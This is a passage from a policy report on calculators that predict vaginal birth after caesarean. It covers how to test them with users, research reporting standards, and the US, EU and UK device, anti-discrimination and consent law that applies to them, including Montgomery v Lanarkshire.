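The bulletin does leave doctors some room to refuse. It defines good candidates as women whose balance of risk and chance of success is acceptable both to them and to their clinician. A doctor could cite that passage when declining to support a woman with a score of 25%. The doctor would still have to explain this judgement about her case, and the bulletin gives no number that could replace the explanation.

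The American College of Nurse-Midwives takes a similar position. Its *Care of the Pregnant Person with a History of Cesarean Birth* (2025) accepts calculators as part of shared decision-making but notes their association with restricted access to VBAC. It also opposes insurers' and institutions' bans on clinicians caring for suitable candidates. Researchers still propose cut-offs, including the 70% that Liu and colleagues suggest for their hospital.

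### Testing the tool with its users

Before releasing a tool, a developer should test it with clinicians and pregnant women, and measure at least the following:

- Whether different clinicians enter the same values from the same record, and how far the percentage moves when they don't.
- Whether a woman can report, some days later, how many of 100 women like her would have a vaginal birth and how many a caesarean.
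- Whether she can name the main risks of both options and roughly how common they are.
- Whether she understands that a narrow interval does not settle how her own labour will end.
- Whether she knows that a low score does not oblige her to have surgery.
- Whether she wrongly believes that changing an input, such as her weight, would change her chance by the amount on the screen.
- How often clinicians in recorded visits explain where the number came from, mention both outcomes and ask about preferences, and whether they do so equally for women with high and low scores.
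- Whether clinicians change their recommendation when the same case comes with a different score or format.

PROCEED's questionnaires on knowledge, decisional conflict and confidence in taking part in the decision are a reasonable starting point. The developer should analyse knowledge and certainty together, because women who are certain of something false are most at risk of a poor choice.

Small tests are enough to find common faults. If one woman in ten misreads a screen, a test with 20 women has an 88% chance of including at least one who does (1 − 0.9²⁰). Measuring the share of women who understand the screen requires a larger sample. To estimate a comprehension rate of 90% to within five percentage points, the developer needs about 140 women, and the same number again in each group that needs a separate estimate, such as women with limited health literacy or those using a translation.

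## Reporting standards and legal requirements

After testing a tool with its users, a developer still has to publish the evidence in a form that others can check, and a hospital has to know whether it may lawfully use the tool. Research groups have written reporting standards, which are voluntary unless a journal or funder requires them. Governments regulate the tool itself, but their rules mostly concern safety, fairness and disclosure, and a calculator can usually meet them without proof that women do better when it is used.

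### Standards for each stage of research

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists what researchers should report when they develop a prediction model or evaluate its performance. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides questions for judging how far to trust such a study. Both cover logistic regression as well as neural networks. Three other standards apply once clinicians start using a tool: DECIDE-AI (2022) for small early studies, SPIRIT-AI (2020) for trial protocols, and CONSORT-AI (2020) for trial results.

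| Stage | Standard | What researchers should provide |
|---|---|---|
| Building or testing a model | TRIPOD+AI | Source and dates of the data, handling of missing values, the full model, calibration as well as discrimination |
| Appraising that study | PROBAST+AI | Answers to 34 questions on participants, predictors, outcome and analysis |
| First use with patients | DECIDE-AI | Who used the tool, how it fitted into their work, how often they overrode it, errors and harms |
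| Planning a trial | SPIRIT-AI | Version of the tool, who enters the data, what staff do with the output |
| Reporting a trial | CONSORT-AI | The same details as they turned out in practice, and an analysis of the tool's errors |

Hunt and colleagues found that many models of emergency caesarean were missing their intercepts, a fault that following TRIPOD+AI would correct. To follow SPIRIT-AI, the researchers running the stepped-wedge trial of the induction calculator would need to state who examines the cervix and what happens when nobody has recorded the result.

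A complete report can still describe a poor model. A developer could fully report that the model was built on data from 183 women and that nobody had tested it elsewhere. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) offers a way to score how fully a paper reports its methods, but a high score does not show whether the model's predicted percentages are right.

### PROBAST+AI applied to a model built on birth certificates

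The 2019 version of PROBAST used one set of questions for both the development and the evaluation of a model. Moons and colleagues now separate the quality of development (16 questions) from the risk of bias in evaluation (18 questions). This is useful because a poorly developed model may still predict well in a sound evaluation, and a flawed evaluation can overstate how well even a carefully developed model predicts.

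Anand's model of VBAC, built on US birth certificates from 2017 to 2023, has far more data than most, but it shares many faults with smaller models. These are the questions that matter most for it, in shortened form:

| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Do the participants represent the women who will use the tool? | Probably no | All of them attempted labour, while many women in counselling will not |
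| Did staff record the predictors without knowing the outcome? | Probably no | Hospitals complete the certificate after the birth |
| Are the predictors available when clinicians would use the model? | No | Weight gain and gestational age are final only at delivery |
| Did the researcher assess the outcome in the same way for everyone? | Probably no | Only women who had a caesarean have an answer about a trial of labour |
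| Is the sample large enough? | Yes | 643,029 records |
| Did the analysis handle missing data properly? | No | Anand dropped 95,213 records (13%) with any missing value |
| After a correction for class imbalance, did anyone recalibrate the predictions? | No, for the neural network | The weights appear to turn a true 75% chance into about 52% |
| Did the test use different records from the training? | Yes | Anand held some back |
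| Could information from the training records have leaked into the test? | Unclear | A woman with two births in those years could have one record in each set |
| Did the evaluation include calibration? | No | Anand reports no calibration check |

The answer on sample size is a clear "yes", but a large enough sample does not make up for the model's other faults. Under the 2019 rules, a high risk of bias in one domain was enough for a high rating overall, and this model has serious problems in at least two, predictors and analysis. Anand could correct several of these with the same records, but the certificates would still lack the reason for the first caesarean.

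No PROBAST+AI question directly concerns the age of the records, so an assessor has to consider it under applicability, which covers whether the participants match the people for whom the model would be used. The VBAC calculator's data, from 1999 to 2002, could therefore come from a well-run registry and be rated at low risk of bias, but still raise serious concern about applicability for a clinic in 2026. Two hospitals could reasonably judge the same published model differently.

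### When American law treats a calculator as a medical device

In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the current guidance on that exclusion and replaced a 2022 version in January. Software has to meet four criteria, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) set out. In plain terms:

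1. It does not process medical images or signals.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as facts from a patient's record.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations and does not dictate the decision.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, and so need not rely mainly on it.

The usual delivery calculators meet the first two criteria because a midwife enters the data from the record. A labour model that takes the fetal heart trace directly as input does not meet the first criterion.

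The third criterion is harder to apply. The 2022 guidance treated a risk score for a specific condition as more than a recommendation, so many calculators could have counted as devices. Under the more lenient new version, the FDA will ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). Mondaq's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* reports similar treatment of certain prediction software. Such software is still legally a device, but the agency does not intend to enforce the device requirements against it. An older FDA policy takes the same approach to simple calculations that clinicians make routinely, such as the Apgar score and the due date. The VBAC calculator is about as simple to run, but its coefficients are estimates from a particular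 group of women, whereas calculating a due date only involves counting weeks.

The VBAC calculator has a good case for meeting the fourth criterion, because a doctor can see every input and look up the published equation. But she can't tell from the inputs or the equation whether a predicted 60% is right at her hospital. A badly calibrated calculator could meet all four criteria, and the FDA would then have no reason to examine it.

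The exclusion applies only to software for health professionals. FDA states that its device policies continue to cover device software intended for patients or caregivers, and the training provider CITI Program describes such tools as "generally device territory". A company that sold a version of PROCEED's tablet tool, which women used themselves, could therefore face requirements that do not apply to the same equation on a doctor's computer. The maker's intention, as shown by things like labelling and advertising, determines which rules apply. A page written for clinicians does not become a patient tool because patients can find it, but it probably does if it invites them to enter their own details.

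The FDA issued the January guidance without seeking public comment (Gonzalez and Newberger, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026). The next day it also reduced its advice on evidence by withdrawing a 2017 document on the clinical evaluation of software that is itself a medical device, according to Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026).

### Discrimination and transparency in American hospitals

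Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", a term that includes paper charts. Since May 2025, hospitals and clinics have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

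Hospitals still have this duty now that race has been removed from the VBAC calculator, because the calculator still uses age. The duty applies even if the tool is free and someone else made it. The regulation does not ban such inputs or prescribe a test. Comparing predicted and observed VBAC rates by age and ethnicity would be an obvious step, but a hospital might argue that staff training was enough. A tool whose predictions are 15 percentage points too low for every group could also easily satisfy the regulation, because the error is the same for all of them.

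A separate federal transparency rule is about to end. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies health-record software. Since January 2025, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about it, including who paid for it, its intended population, its training data, how its developers validated it and how they would monitor it. Developers have also had to manage the tool's risks. A new rule, HTI-5, removes both requirements. It takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, so the old duties still apply in early December.

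These duties only ever covered some delivery calculators. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) quotes a definition of predictive tools that includes any model whose output depends on relationships learned from data, and Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability Focuses on AI* notes that algebraic equations can qualify. A logistic regression inside the electronic health record was therefore covered if the record software's developer supplied it. A calculator on a free web page was not covered, and a hospital that programmed the equation itself did not have to write the label required of a vendor.

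ONC made the change because, it said, clinicians seldom opened the information during care, compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the anti-discrimination rule. At the proposal stage it also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. Nonalgorithmic replies that the main readers were the hospital staff who choose and monitor tools, and that many tools fall outside FDA review. That reply is persuasive for delivery calculators, since a hospital needs the facts on the label to plan a local validation. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 items into their purchase contracts. That would work for a commercial product, but not for a free web calculator, which a hospital uses without a contract.

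### Device law and the AI Act in the European Union

The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation covers software intended for the prediction or prognosis of disease. It also covers software intended to investigate a physiological state, which arguably includes a tool that estimates how a pregnancy will end, even if birth does not count as a disease. The regulation has no general exemption for software that a clinician can review, and offering the tool for free does not exempt it.

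Software that informs decisions about treatment is normally in class IIa. It moves up to class IIb if those decisions could lead to a surgical intervention, which seems to be the case for a calculator that helps a woman choose between labour and a caesarean. In either class, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the product before it goes on the market. An equation that a university group posts online is unlikely to have had this assessment. Hospitals may make and use their own devices under lighter requirements if, among other conditions, no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs.

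European rules also require manufacturers to show clinical evidence of a benefit that outweighs the risks, which is closer to the right standard than anything in the American rules. For software that supplies information, however, European guidance accepts that the benefit may be accurate information. A well-calibrated calculator could therefore meet this requirement even if using it changed neither women's choices nor their rate of complications.

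The AI Act adds requirements for "high-risk" systems, including AI in medical devices that need assessment by a notified body. Manufacturers will have to show that their data suit the intended population, keep logs, and design the tool so that people can oversee it. The Act as passed in 2024 applies these requirements to such devices from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing a delay until August 2028. Either way, they are not yet in force in December 2026. Commission guidelines place some established uses of logistic regression outside the Act's definition of AI, so the Act may never cover the older calculators, although it would cover a neural network like Anand's.

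### British device rules and *Montgomery v Lanarkshire*

Great Britain still regulates medical devices under its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, as amended, which derive from older European directives, while Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation. Under the British regulator's guidance, decision-support software is usually a device if it applies automated reasoning, including simple calculation, to a patient's data. Most stand-alone software has traditionally been in the lowest class, where the manufacturer declares its own compliance and registers the product. A foreign manufacturer also needs a representative in the UK. A midwife in Manchester who uses an Australian web application would have to check that it meets these requirements as well as check its accuracy.

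The law of consent affects British counselling more directly. Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, which makes large babies more likely. Her risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders stick after the head is born, was about 9–10%. Her obstetrician did not mention this risk, partly because the risk of serious injury to the baby was much lower, and partly because she believed that women told about shoulder dystocia would ask for a caesarean. When Montgomery gave birth in 1999, her son's shoulders stuck, and he was born with cerebral palsy and an injured arm.

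In Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell a patient about material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or ought to know that this particular patient would. The court held that whether a risk is material cannot be reduced to a percentage, because its importance also depends on what would happen if it occurred and on what the patient values.

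*Montgomery* does not oblige a clinician to use a calculator. It does make it legally risky to book a caesarean for a woman with a low score without discussing labour, as some American clinicians did. Withholding an option because of what the patient might choose is close to what the obstetrician did in 1999, although that obstetrician preferred vaginal birth to caesarean. A court might also find it material that nobody had tested the tool at the hospital, especially if the clinician relied on its number to recommend surgery, but this is an inference from the ruling, which did not decide the point.

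In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors may use their professional judgement to decide which alternatives are reasonable, provided a responsible body of colleagues would support that judgement. A doctor need not, for example, offer labour to a woman with a vertical scar in the upper uterus. For most women with one earlier caesarean, British guidance supports both labour and a planned repeat caesarean, so a low score alone would be a weak reason to omit either. A claimant must also show that accurate information would have changed her choice. A woman wrongly told that her chance of vaginal birth was 65% would therefore have no claim if she would still have attempted labour at 30%.

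### Compliance without evidence of benefit

An American hospital could use the VBAC calculator daily and comply with every federal rule described here without comparing a single prediction with its own births. The legal position depends little on results. For example, caesareans fell after the induction calculator was introduced in Philadelphia in 2018 and rose at a second unit in 2023, but neither finding would change whether a clinician can review the basis for the calculator's output. Moons and colleagues describe the use of prediction models as "largely unregulated and non-standardised".

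There is a reasonable case for regulating simple tools lightly. Anyone can check the arithmetic of a published equation, and a clinician sees the result before anything happens to the patient. Without a calculator, clinicians would still make predictions in their heads. Strict rules would also most burden university groups that give their tools away and cannot afford an assessment by a notified body. Some would withdraw their calculators, and others would leave an outdated equation online to avoid another assessment. Recalibration could also become harder, because a European hospital that alters someone else's device may take on the legal duties of a manufacturer.

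The weak point in this argument is that doctors cannot tell whether an equation's percentages are right by reading it. The 2007 equation was public, but no doctor could have learned from its coefficients that many of its predictions would be far too high in Addis Ababa. Review by clinicians is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because people tend to accept a computer's suggestion, and some clinicians in the NewYork-Presbyterian survey had not heard of the 2021 revision.

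Simplicity is a good reason to spare a calculator's makers a long approval process, but it doesn't excuse them from publishing calibration results or hospitals from checking calibration locally. The FDA already lets makers of AI devices seek advance approval for a specified plan of later changes. Regulators could partly solve the problem with recalibration by treating a hospital's yearly intercept adjustment the same way.
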